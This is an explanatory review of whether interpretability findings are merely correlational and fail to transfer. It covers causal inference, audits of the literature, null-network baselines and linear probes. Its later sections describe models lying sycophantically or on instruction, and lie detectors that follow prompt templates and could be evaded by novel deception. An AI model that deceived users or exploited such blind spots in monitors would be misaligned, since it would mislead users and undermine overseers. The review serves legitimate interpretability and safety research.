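# Does interpretability find only weak correlations that fail to generalise to new systems?

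## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Interpretability is artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a model does by examining its internal workings, whereas ordinary testing scores the model's answers to questions. Most of the work now concerns large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Training automatically adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for the attempt to recover that procedure, which researchers often compare to turning compiled software back into readable source code. The term is now used much more broadly. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses, from a strict one that requires a claim about causes to a loose one that covers the whole field.

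Some sceptics argue that interpretability research has produced correlations and rules of thumb, which stop working when the inputs or the model change, and that it has therefore not produced understanding. This argument combines three claims that can be true or false separately.

One objection is that interpretability's findings are correlational, not causal. On this view, researchers have shown that some internal quantity rises and falls with a behaviour, but not that the quantity produces the behaviour. Similarly, a barometer's reading drops before a storm, but pushing the needle down would not cause one.

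A separate claim is that the findings are narrow rules that cover the cases someone has checked, and not understanding. Understanding should let a researcher predict what the model will do in a case nobody has checked, and people in the field mostly accept that standard. Three papers set standards for understanding or explanation that a collection of checked cases would not meet. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, defines understanding by prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats an explanation as useful to the extent that it helps someone predict and manipulate the system and survives interventions and noise. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and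 Jaburi) calls for explanations that are causal and falsifiable.

A finding transfers if it holds on inputs or models other than the ones studied. The sceptic claims that findings usually do not transfer.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. Barometers predict the weather in places where nobody has tested one, so a correlation can transfer very well. Cutting a wire in a radio and hearing the sound stop is causal evidence, but only about that radio. A researcher with a complete, correct account of one language model might still know little about the next one.

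### The inside of a language model

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then combines information from them in proportion to the weights. A feed-forward block in the same layer then processes each token's vector separately.

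Attention heads and feed-forward blocks both add their output to a token's vector rather than overwriting it. If *r* is the vector on entering a layer and the heads together produce *A*, the vector becomes *r* + *A*. In the standard arrangement, the feed-forward block then reads that sum and produces *M*, so the vector leaves the layer as *r* + *A* + *M*. This running sum is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for each possible next token. Several components can add the same information to the stream, so a behaviour need not have a single location.

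A network's parameters stay fixed once training ends. Most interpretability work studies its activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing an input and which change with every input. A feature is a direction or subspace of activations that researchers take to represent a concept, but showing that it does represent the concept requires separate evidence.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property of the input or output, such as whether a film review is favourable. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry matches a recognisable concept. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers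 claim carries out a given behaviour.

The best-known circuit involves induction heads. Given the text "ABABA", a model can predict "B" by finding an earlier "A" and copying the token that came after it. One attention head records which token came before each token. Another, the induction head, uses that record to find the token to copy.

### Who holds the doubt

Much of the doubt comes from interpretability researchers. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) start from two recurring problems: findings that do not generalise, and causal interpretations that go further than the evidence. They cite probes that reach high accuracy even though steering along the same direction fails to change behaviour reliably, and edits to a model's stored facts that stop working when someone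 rephrases the question. "Weak" is therefore slightly misleading, because many of the correlations at issue are strong under the conditions where researchers measured them, and the problems appear under other conditions.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing what each claim seems to assert with what its method can establish. Roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This finding is more about wording than results, because it depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". The researchers blame an immature vocabulary, not unreliable experiments. Still, readers cannot take causal language in this literature at face value.

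In the Open Problems review, Sharkey and colleagues write that probes detect correlations, which leaves open whether the model uses the property a probe finds.

Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests they ran. In the interpretability version, Méloux and colleagues set the parameters of BERT, an older language model, at random, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and trained a simple probe on each layer. The probes predicted the reviews' sentiment with non-trivial accuracy although the network had learned nothing. This happens because a random network still passes along traces of the words it received, and words like "terrible" indicate the sentiment. A successful probe may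 therefore reveal little about what training has put into a model. Comparing each result with the same analysis of a randomised network removes some of these false discoveries, but Méloux and colleagues regard passing that comparison as a very low bar.

They link the correlation claim to the transfer claim through a deeper problem. The available evidence often fits several explanations equally well, which statisticians call a lack of identifiability. Explanations that give the same predictions on every input a researcher has tried may give different ones on the next, so an explanation chosen for convenience is likely to transfer poorly. Causal explanations have the same problem, since a network may have several redundant routes to the same output.

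Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that models are complex systems that are hard to explain in terms of their smallest parts, and that mechanistic interpretability has so far produced almost nothing useful. Segerie argues in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that interpretability explains phenomena that people have already discovered by other means, and that it is a poor guide to future systems.

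Among the defenders, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in April 2025 for more work on interpretability and hopes for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), defends the aim of fully understanding networks and cites progress towards simpler, more faithful circuits. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the critics' positions one by one but concedes that the field has no success story in AI safety. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind is somewhere between the two camps. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports disappointment with attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks but argues that partial understanding is still useful.

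### Transfer to what?

Anyone who claims that a finding does not generalise needs to say what changed. The smallest change is a new input to the same model. Inputs are in-distribution if they are of the kind a method was fitted or tested on, and out-of-distribution if they differ systematically from that kind. For example, if a researcher fits a probe for sentiment on English film reviews, other English film reviews held out for testing are in-distribution, while hotel complaints and Finnish film reviews are out-of-distribution.

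Whether text counts as new depends on the method being tested. A language model may have read millions of hotel complaints in training, so that they are new only to the probe. If the probe fails on them, the model may still handle sentiment the same way in both kinds of text, and the probe may have learned something specific to films. The model may also handle the two kinds of text differently, and the probe's failure alone does not show which explanation is right.

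A finding can be tested on models that differ from the original to varying degrees. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A retrained copy has the same architecture and data but a different random starting point, set by the seed. This is the mildest test of transfer between models, and a finding that fails it is an accident of one training run. More demanding tests use other sizes of the same design, then other families, where a different developer has usually changed the data and training recipe too. The most demanding use new architectures, which may lack the parts a finding refers to, so that a claim about attention heads, for example, has no direct meaning in a network without attention.

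Even between seeds, it takes some thought to say what would count as the same finding. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first head in layer 3 to do the same job in two copies. Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

- they perform the same function;
- they sit at a similar depth;
- they emerge at a similar point in training;
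- they stand in the same relation to other components;
- they occupy a similar region of the space of possible parameters.

Whether a finding transfers can depend on what is compared. Trott examined nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open English-language models, and looked for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared at about the same stage of training across seeds, but their position varied more, so the finding transferred in timing but not really in location. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found a similar pattern in the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters. The model's ability to settle the meaning of ambiguous words developed in much the same way across seeds, while the layer containing the key heads varied. Both results come from very small models, and Trott measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't establish what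 they do for the model.

### Results, methods and principles

Finally, the claim is ambiguous about what should generalise to new systems. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish whether methods transfer from whether conclusions do, and it helps to divide conclusions further into particular results and general principles.

A result is a statement about one model, such as that a particular head in a particular layer is an induction head. A method is a repeatable procedure, such as feeding a model repeated sequences and scoring every head on how strongly it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. A principle is a claim about models in general, for instance that networks trained to predict text will develop induction heads. The broadest proposed principle is the universality hypothesis, that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and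 circuits. If it is true, some of what we learn from one model also applies to the others.

Results, methods and principles each need their own test. A result rarely carries over to another model unchanged. Training assigns the coordinates of the residual stream afresh in every run, so a direction that a probe finds in one model has no particular meaning in another unless someone works out a translation between the two. A larger model may also use vectors with more dimensions. This matters little if the method is easy to run again, so the test for a method is whether it gives equally good results on a new model with a reasonable amount of effort. The test for a principle is whether a researcher can use it to predict what a new model contains before examining it.

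A method can generalise even when its results do not fully do so, as in a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. According to AI Frontiers, researchers managed to scale up circuit-finding techniques to a model of that size, though it took months of intensive work. But the components they identified performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Principles can transfer more widely than either. Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with helping engineers to improve state space models, networks that carry information forward in a compressed running state and do not depend on attention. No particular induction head could have transferred to such a design, but engineers could apply the idea that a language model benefits from some way of finding an earlier token and recalling what followed it. Trott thinks induction heads are a promising candidate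 for generalisation for much the same reason, since their function is defined over sequences of tokens and is clearly useful for predicting the next one.

Critics and defenders often mean different things. A critic who complains that a probe breaks on the next model is talking about a result, while a defender who replies that one can always train another probe is talking about the method. That reply is good when labelled examples are available for the new model, but it is much weaker for a property that nobody can yet label there, such as whether a future system is deceiving its developers. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the models its team most wants to understand do not exist yet, so the team has to study current models as stand-ins.

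## What observation and intervention each allow one to conclude

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies when data support a claim about cause and effect. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, arranges its questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung is association, which concerns whether two things vary together. The middle rung is intervention, which concerns whether changing one thing changes the other. The top rung is counterfactuals, which concern how a particular case that has already happened would have turned out if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not settle questions on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues use the ladder to work out what each interpretability method can establish.

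The running example is refusal, where a chat model declines to answer a harmful request. Let *x* be the prompt, *h* the activations at some layer, and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

### Association

A researcher runs many prompts through the model, recording a layer's activations *h* and whether the model refused, *y*. If knowing *h* changes the odds of refusal, then p(y|h), the probability of *y* given an observed *h*, differs from the overall probability p(y). A probe that predicts refusals from the activations provides this kind of evidence. The researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, meaning that an outside classifier can read it there, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model uses the information the probe finds. Joshi and colleagues also class attention maps and records of which SAE features fire as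 associational, since the researcher observes the computation without altering it.

### Intervention

In an intervention, the researcher overwrites *h* with a chosen value *h′* while the model is running and lets the later layers run as usual. Pearl writes this as do(h := h′). Pearl and Bareinboim's *External Validity* (2014) defines the operation by treating a system as a list of equations, one for each variable. The "do" operation replaces the equation for *h* with *h* = *h′* and leaves every other equation unchanged. The probability of *y* in the altered system is written p(y|do(h := h′)).

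The distribution p(y|do(h)) can be very different from p(y|h). Suppose that a hidden fair coin *U* sets both the activation and the output, so that h := U and y := U. Whenever we observe h = 1, y is also 1, so p(y=1|h=1) is 1. But forcing *h* to 1 has no effect on the output, which still copies the coin. Therefore p(y=1|do(h := 1)) is 0.5, the same as without the intervention.

Statisticians call *U* a confounder. In a language model, *U* could be an earlier layer's encoding of another concept, such as the presence of violent words, that affects both *h* and refusal.

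*h* can predict *y* even if changing *h* has no effect on *y*. As long as the same coin flip sets both, anyone who reads *h* can predict *y* without error. But if something else sets *h* on a new kind of input, the correlation disappears, and no one could have foreseen this from the original data, however much of it they had.

A successful intervention is evidence that overwriting these activations changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network may have the same effect. It also doesn't show that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusal). The tested conditions include the value the researcher writes in. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares two common ways of knocking out a neuron, setting it to zero and giving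 it a value resampled from elsewhere, and the two methods give completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

### Counterfactuals

Suppose a jailbreak prompt x₀ produced activations h₀ and a harmful answer y₀. The counterfactual question is which value *h′* would have made the model refuse x₀. The notation y_{h←h′}(x₀) denotes the output on x₀ when *h* is set to *h′* and everything else about the run is held fixed.

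One cannot answer this question from average effects. In a variant of the toy system, *h* is one fair coin flip, *V* is a second, hidden one, and *y* is 1 exactly when the two differ. Forcing *h* to 1 gives *y* = 1 half the time, and so does forcing it to 0. On average *h* has no effect, yet in every case flipping *h* would have flipped *y*. A researcher who ablated *h* across many prompts and looked only at the mean would discard a component on which every output depends.

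Pearl's method for computing counterfactuals has three steps. The first infers from the observation that *h* = 1 and *y* = 1 that *V* must have been 0. The second sets *h* to 0, and the third recomputes *y* with *V* still at 0, which gives *y* = 0. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are therefore intervention results stated in stronger language.

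That seems too strict for the simplest case. Méloux and colleagues describe a network as a system of equations in which the input determines everything else, which leaves nothing hidden to infer. If a researcher keeps the prompt, overwrites the activation and reruns the model, with the same random numbers if it samples its words, the result is the counterfactual output for that prompt. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. Their caution applies more clearly to questions about human concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had classed the request as harmful, because nobody can change that classification without first knowing which activations make it up.

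Even a correct counterfactual covers one prompt. Extending it to the next prompt takes further assumptions about how the model works.

### Identifiability

The first toy system, in which the coin sets both *h* and *y*, produces the same observations as a chain in which the coin sets *h* and *h* sets *y*. In each, *h* and *y* are both 1 half the time and both 0 the other half. But forcing *h* to 1 gives *y* = 1 with probability 0.5 in the first system and with certainty in the chain. Someone who has only observed *h* and *y* cannot tell which probability is right.

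The effect of *h* on *y* is therefore not identifiable from these data. In the definition that Pearl and Bareinboim give, a causal question *Q* is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy those assumptions and generate the same distribution of data also give the same answer:

P(M₁) = P(M₂) ⇒ Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

Even a billion more observations of the coin would not help with this problem, but a single well-chosen intervention would, and so would a justified assumption that nothing except *h* affects *y*.

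Interpretability researchers are better placed to intervene than doctors or economists, since they can overwrite any activation as often as they like. Méloux and colleagues accept that the average effect of overwriting a component is identifiable, because the researcher has fully specified both the model and the intervention. But that effect does not establish the claim researchers usually make next, that the mechanism is located in that component. If a network has redundant routes, a circuit containing only one of them will pass the test, and so will a circuit containing only another.

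In practice, several explanations can fit the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which Méloux and others trained small networks on logical functions and enumerated every valid explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error and several interpretations of each circuit, and the number of explanations grew dramatically with network size. The paper's own results suggest that the problem persists in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports tests of every subset of the neuron groups that a circuit study would name, in pre-trained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

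Some ambiguity in an explanation is harmless. Joshi and colleagues use the phrase "up to an equivalence class" for identifying a set of explanations that fit the available evidence equally well, and they argue that different tasks can tolerate different classes. A description of the activations is enough to sort prompts into two groups if it keeps the groups on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Editing a single stored fact requires a much more specific description, because the editor has to pick out individual elements.

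If all the honest texts in a dataset are also formal, a direction that separates them from the rest could represent honesty or formality. A researcher can find out which by adding honest texts that are informal. The problem has been compared to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one, which can be done with a magnet but not by looking at the filings or weighing them.

### Why a measured effect may not carry over

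Pearl and Bareinboim call a causal effect transportable if there is a formal justification for applying it to a new population. This justification is needed because an experiment measures an average effect over the cases it included, and that average can differ in another population even when every underlying mechanism is the same.

Their standard illustration, which appears in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment *x* on an outcome *y* in each age group *z*. New York has a different mix of ages, so the average from Los Angeles will be wrong there. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, the cure is to reweight the results by New York's ages:

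p_NY(y|do(x)) = Σ_z p_LA(y|do(x), z) × p_NY(z)

The same arithmetic applies to a language model. A steering direction might raise the refusal rate by 50 percentage points on openly harmful requests and have no effect on harmful requests disguised as fiction. If 90% of the test prompts are open requests, the researcher will measure a rise of 45 points. If only 20% of the harmful prompts after release are open requests, the rise will be 10 points. The effect is smaller because the mix of prompts has changed, even though the experiment was sound and the model is the same.

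The correction works only if the researchers recorded the right grouping. If a trial did not record age, its results could not be corrected for age afterwards, and a steering study that never separated open requests from disguised ones would have the same problem. The treatment also must not affect the grouping. If *z* is a biomarker that the treatment alters, weighting by its ordinary frequency gives the wrong answer.

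Pearl and Bareinboim built their theory for populations that researchers can observe but not experiment on. Interpretability researchers can usually rerun an experiment on new prompts, at least in the same model. But they can neither observe nor intervene on prompts that nobody has written yet, so for those they must rely on assumptions about what stays constant. According to Pearl and Bareinboim, scientists rarely publish such assumptions, preferring to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

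Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to adopt these tools. For example, they ask whether transport criteria could predict which prompts an edit to a model's stored facts will generalise to, before anyone makes the edit. They leave tests of such predictions to future work, and for now the theory is more useful for explaining known failures than for predicting new ones.

### Two audits of the literature

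The pilot study by Joshi and colleagues gave each of 186 claims two positions on the ladder, one for the method behind it and one for its wording. "Correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording ranked higher than its method. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the 50 papers, extracted the claims and classified them under human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims independently.

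Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had a gap between the evidence and the claim (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). In most of these, the two were one rung apart, typically because a patching result was described in counterfactual language. In 12.4% of all claims they were two rungs apart, typically because a probe result was reported as something the model "encodes". The rate was practically the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain the pattern. It averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers.

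These figures depend heavily on the coding. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47.0%. The rate also ranged from 34% to 66% depending on which model did the classifying, and Opus 4.5 itself produced 41.9% when given a fixed prompt. Agreement between the models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the methods but only 0.56 for the wording, which was below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. The models were probably trained on much the same literature, so even this level of agreement may overstate how clear the categories are.

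The study also classifies its most important verb, "encodes", inconsistently. The codebook puts it on the counterfactual rung, but the checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. An author who followed the checklist could therefore be assigned a two-rung gap under the codebook.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether papers state the assumptions that their causal claims need. Activation patching, for instance, requires the assumption that overwriting an activation does not activate a normally inactive pathway, and later work on patching illusions showed that this can happen. A large patching effect shows what changed, but not why that change singles out one mechanism.

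One coder examined ten papers chosen to cover four kinds of method, and two coders then rated 30 papers separately. Cohen's kappa measures the two coders' agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the coders judged | Result for the ten papers | Kappa for the 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 8 implicitly causal, 2 explicitly causal without stating a basis | 0.56 |
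| Statement of identification assumptions | 0 with a dedicated section, 6 with partial discussion, 4 with none | 0.26 |
| Test that could refute the claim | 0 with a test, 3 with a partial one, 7 with none | 0.52 |
| Validation score standing in for assumptions | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 0.43 |

Lin and Liu emphasise that none of the 30 papers has a section on identification assumptions either. But the coders saw only those papers' titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, where no such section could appear, so the count of zero provides almost no information. The result for the ten papers is better evidence, although a dedicated section is a demanding standard and six of the ten partly discuss their assumptions. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers count as using a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements. Lin and Liu take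 the coders' low agreement about assumptions as a sign that papers state them unclearly, but an unclear coding rule would also produce low agreement.

Neither audit tested whether any finding is true, and loose causal wording does not make a finding false. "The circuit" may mean "the circuit we found". One of the papers that Joshi and colleagues used to calibrate the annotators claims to have fully reverse-engineered a learned algorithm. Its methods do not support a claim that strong, but several groups have since replicated its findings. The wording still matters because a reader who cannot tell whether "encodes" means "a probe can read it" or "the model depends on it" does not know what to expect on new inputs.

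Lin and Liu propose that authors say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test the core ones in some way and explain what would follow if they failed. They borrow this practice from economics, where it gave critics something specific to challenge, though disputes about causes continued. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for claims about minimal circuits, with a tool that prompts a language model to check a written explanation for evidence on each point. Such a tool can show that authors reported a check, but not that the circuit passed it.

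### Findings that also appear in untrained networks

The "dead salmon" argument, published by Méloux and colleagues in December 2025, is that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can find plausible structure in an untrained network. Intervening on the network does not prevent this, because overwriting part of a random network also changes its output.

Their remedy is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, which turns the comparison with randomised networks into a formal test. The researcher runs the whole analysis on a set of null networks, such as copies with all their parameters re-randomised. If *B* is the number of null networks and *k* is the number that score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). With 20 null networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a finding passes the customary 5% threshold only if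 the real network scores higher than all 20.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing results, with 20 null networks for each:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on randomised copies. The advantage of the trained model did grow in the later layers.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline that ignores the network.
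- For the latitude and longitude of places, the final layers of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters clearly beat copies that kept the trained word vectors but had random layers above them.

Some findings pass the test and others fail, which is evidence against the view that all probing results are artefacts. Failing the test doesn't prove that training contributed nothing, because a small real difference can be missed in 20 noisy comparisons.

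Whether a result appears to beat chance depends heavily on the baseline used. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physics equations, whose outputs vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across locations, a common chance baseline, does not work for these networks because it destroys the smoothness, so every smooth concept easily beats the baseline. The study instead compares each network with five untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations, and counts a result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of that group.

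Méloux and colleagues also ask researchers to report uncertainty about the explanation itself, as clinical trials report confidence intervals. This would show whether the question is identifiable, which a single best explanation does not show. If it is, the range of possible explanations narrows as data accumulate; otherwise, several incompatible explanations remain however much data researchers collect.

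If a probe does better on the trained model than on a null network, training put something into the model, but this does not show that the model uses it. Suppose training had produced the first toy system, in which *h* and *y* both copy the coin. A probe on *h* would easily do better than one on a randomised network in which *h* did not copy the coin, yet forcing *h* to 1 would not change the output.

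## Whether probes detect a property or its correlates

A probe that outperforms a similar probe trained on a randomised network may still be detecting a correlate of the property it is named after, rather than the property itself. The difference matters in practice because AI companies now run probes on deployed models to catch misuse.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to detect lies. They collect a language model's responses, label each one 1 for a lie or 0 for an honest answer, and record the residual stream at one layer as the model processes each response. They then average the tokens' vectors over the response, or use the vector of one token such as the last, to get a single vector *h*. The probe turns *h* into a probability:

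p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The vector *w* holds one weight for each coordinate of *h*, *w* · *h* multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds the results, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the total, *w* · *h* + *b*, into a number between 0 and 1, so a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make *p* high for lies and low for honest answers, without changing the language model. The vector *w* is a direction, and the probe measures how far *h* lies along it. The same formula works when *h* is the output of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations.

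A researcher needs a threshold to act on the score. Liars' Bench, a benchmark of 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open models produced, sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. Researchers also report the AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1.0 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means honest answers tend to score higher than lies.

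A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful detector. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested a probe at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. The probe ranked one of the benchmark's sets of lies well but flagged none of them at the 1% threshold. This can happen when all the scores shift downwards in a new setting but keep their order.

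### Decodability and use

A high score might also mean that the probe has learned the task from its labels, with little help from the language model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task gives each word a label chosen at random. The language model cannot contain these labels, so any success comes from the probe's capacity to memorise. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that identified parts of speech with 97% accuracy and the random labels with 92% would have a selectivity of 5 points. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that identified parts of speech with similar accuracy.

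*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best strategy for a probe is pure memorisation.

Later controls test whether a specific confound explains a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Patching in early states succeeds more often than patching in late ones, so a probe could score well using position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

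Shuffling can also show how much of a score comes from the structure of the dataset. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) used BERT's word vectors to predict properties that people associate with words, such as what a dog eats. On one dataset the predictions scored 0.25, where the highest score the method could reach was 0.27, and shuffled properties still scored 0.10. Replacing each word's category with a random one lowered the score only to 0.23. Abdelhalim and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect dataset structure and not meaning. That seems too strong, because the real properties scored more than twice as high as the shuffled ones.

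*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity, meaning much higher accuracy on real labels than on random ones, as a sign that the activations encode the target property. But comparing against random labels tests only for memorisation. If a probe for honesty detects formality instead, it will still have high selectivity, because the activations do encode formality.

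Selectivity also doesn't show whether the model uses the property. Testing that requires an intervention. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found directions in Llama-3.1-8B that separate true statements from false ones, then steered along them while the model answered factual questions. Steering along the direction that worked across every kind of truth they had collected lowered the log-probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones by 0.07 on average. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised it by 0.05 on average. Both effects are small, but the direction that detected truth most broadly did not help the model favour correct answers.

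A probe can be a useful monitor even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, just as a barometer helps predict the weather without causing it, as long as the correlation holds in the new setting. One proposal for making that more likely is to place probes on variables that interventions have shown to affect the model's output.

### How a shortcut passes its tests

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for tone on 1,000 reviews, half of them favourable. Of the 500 favourable reviews, 450 are about films and 50 are about hotels, and the split is reversed for the unfavourable ones. A probe that detects only topic, and labels film reviews favourable and hotel reviews unfavourable, would classify 90% of these reviews correctly.

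Held-out reviews from the same collection will not reveal the problem, because topic matches tone in 90% of those too. Accuracy falls to 50% in a collection where half the reviews on each topic are favourable, and to 10% in one where 90% of film reviews are unfavourable and 90% of hotel reviews are favourable. In all three collections, the probe gives one score to every film review and another to every hotel review, so its AUROC also goes from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.1.

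An accuracy of 10% is more informative than one of 50%, which is what guessing would give. A probe that is nearly always wrong is detecting something correlated with the label, but with the sign reversed.

A probe may learn to detect topic even when the activations also encode tone. The residual stream has thousands of coordinates, often more than there are training examples, so many different directions fit the labels. The usual penalty on large weights favours the property that changes the activations most. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it from the activations, and searched again. They could repeat this about 20 times in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 times in larger models.

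### Probes for truth and lies

Early truth probes, from 2023, failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an explanation from the researchers Marks and Tegmark, who suspected that such probes pick up features that merely accompany truth in the training data.

Ying and colleagues tested this over a wider range, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built sets of true and false definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, and added two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lying, the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, so true statements get the label "lie" because they break the user's expectation.

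Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and those trained on one of the five ordinary kinds of truth transferred well to the others. Their AUROCs fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, partly because of the labels, since a probe that learns to classify true statements as lies will rank ordinary statements in reverse.

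A probe trained on all the kinds of deception together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. One direction can therefore detect all of them, but because training included every kind, the result is not evidence of transfer to a new one. Ying and colleagues warn that novel kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

Good transfer between topics can also mislead. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained each probe on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject (geography, science or history), and each probe separated lies from honest answers perfectly on the other two. But every lie came from the same role-play template and every honest answer from a short direct question, so the probes may have detected the template, as Nyoma acknowledges.

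*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests which correlates existing probes follow, using data in which each suspected correlate conflicts with the truth. In the test for compliance with instructions, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe must compare "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, some close to zero. The exception scored 0.956 on this test but 0.000 on another, in which the truth conflicted with the stated belief of a character the model was playing.

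Von Klinski and colleagues also had models play characters such as a flat-earther, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A published probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" scored 0.901 when the true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from the character. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, it scored 0.328, so much of its earlier success had apparently come from the prompt.

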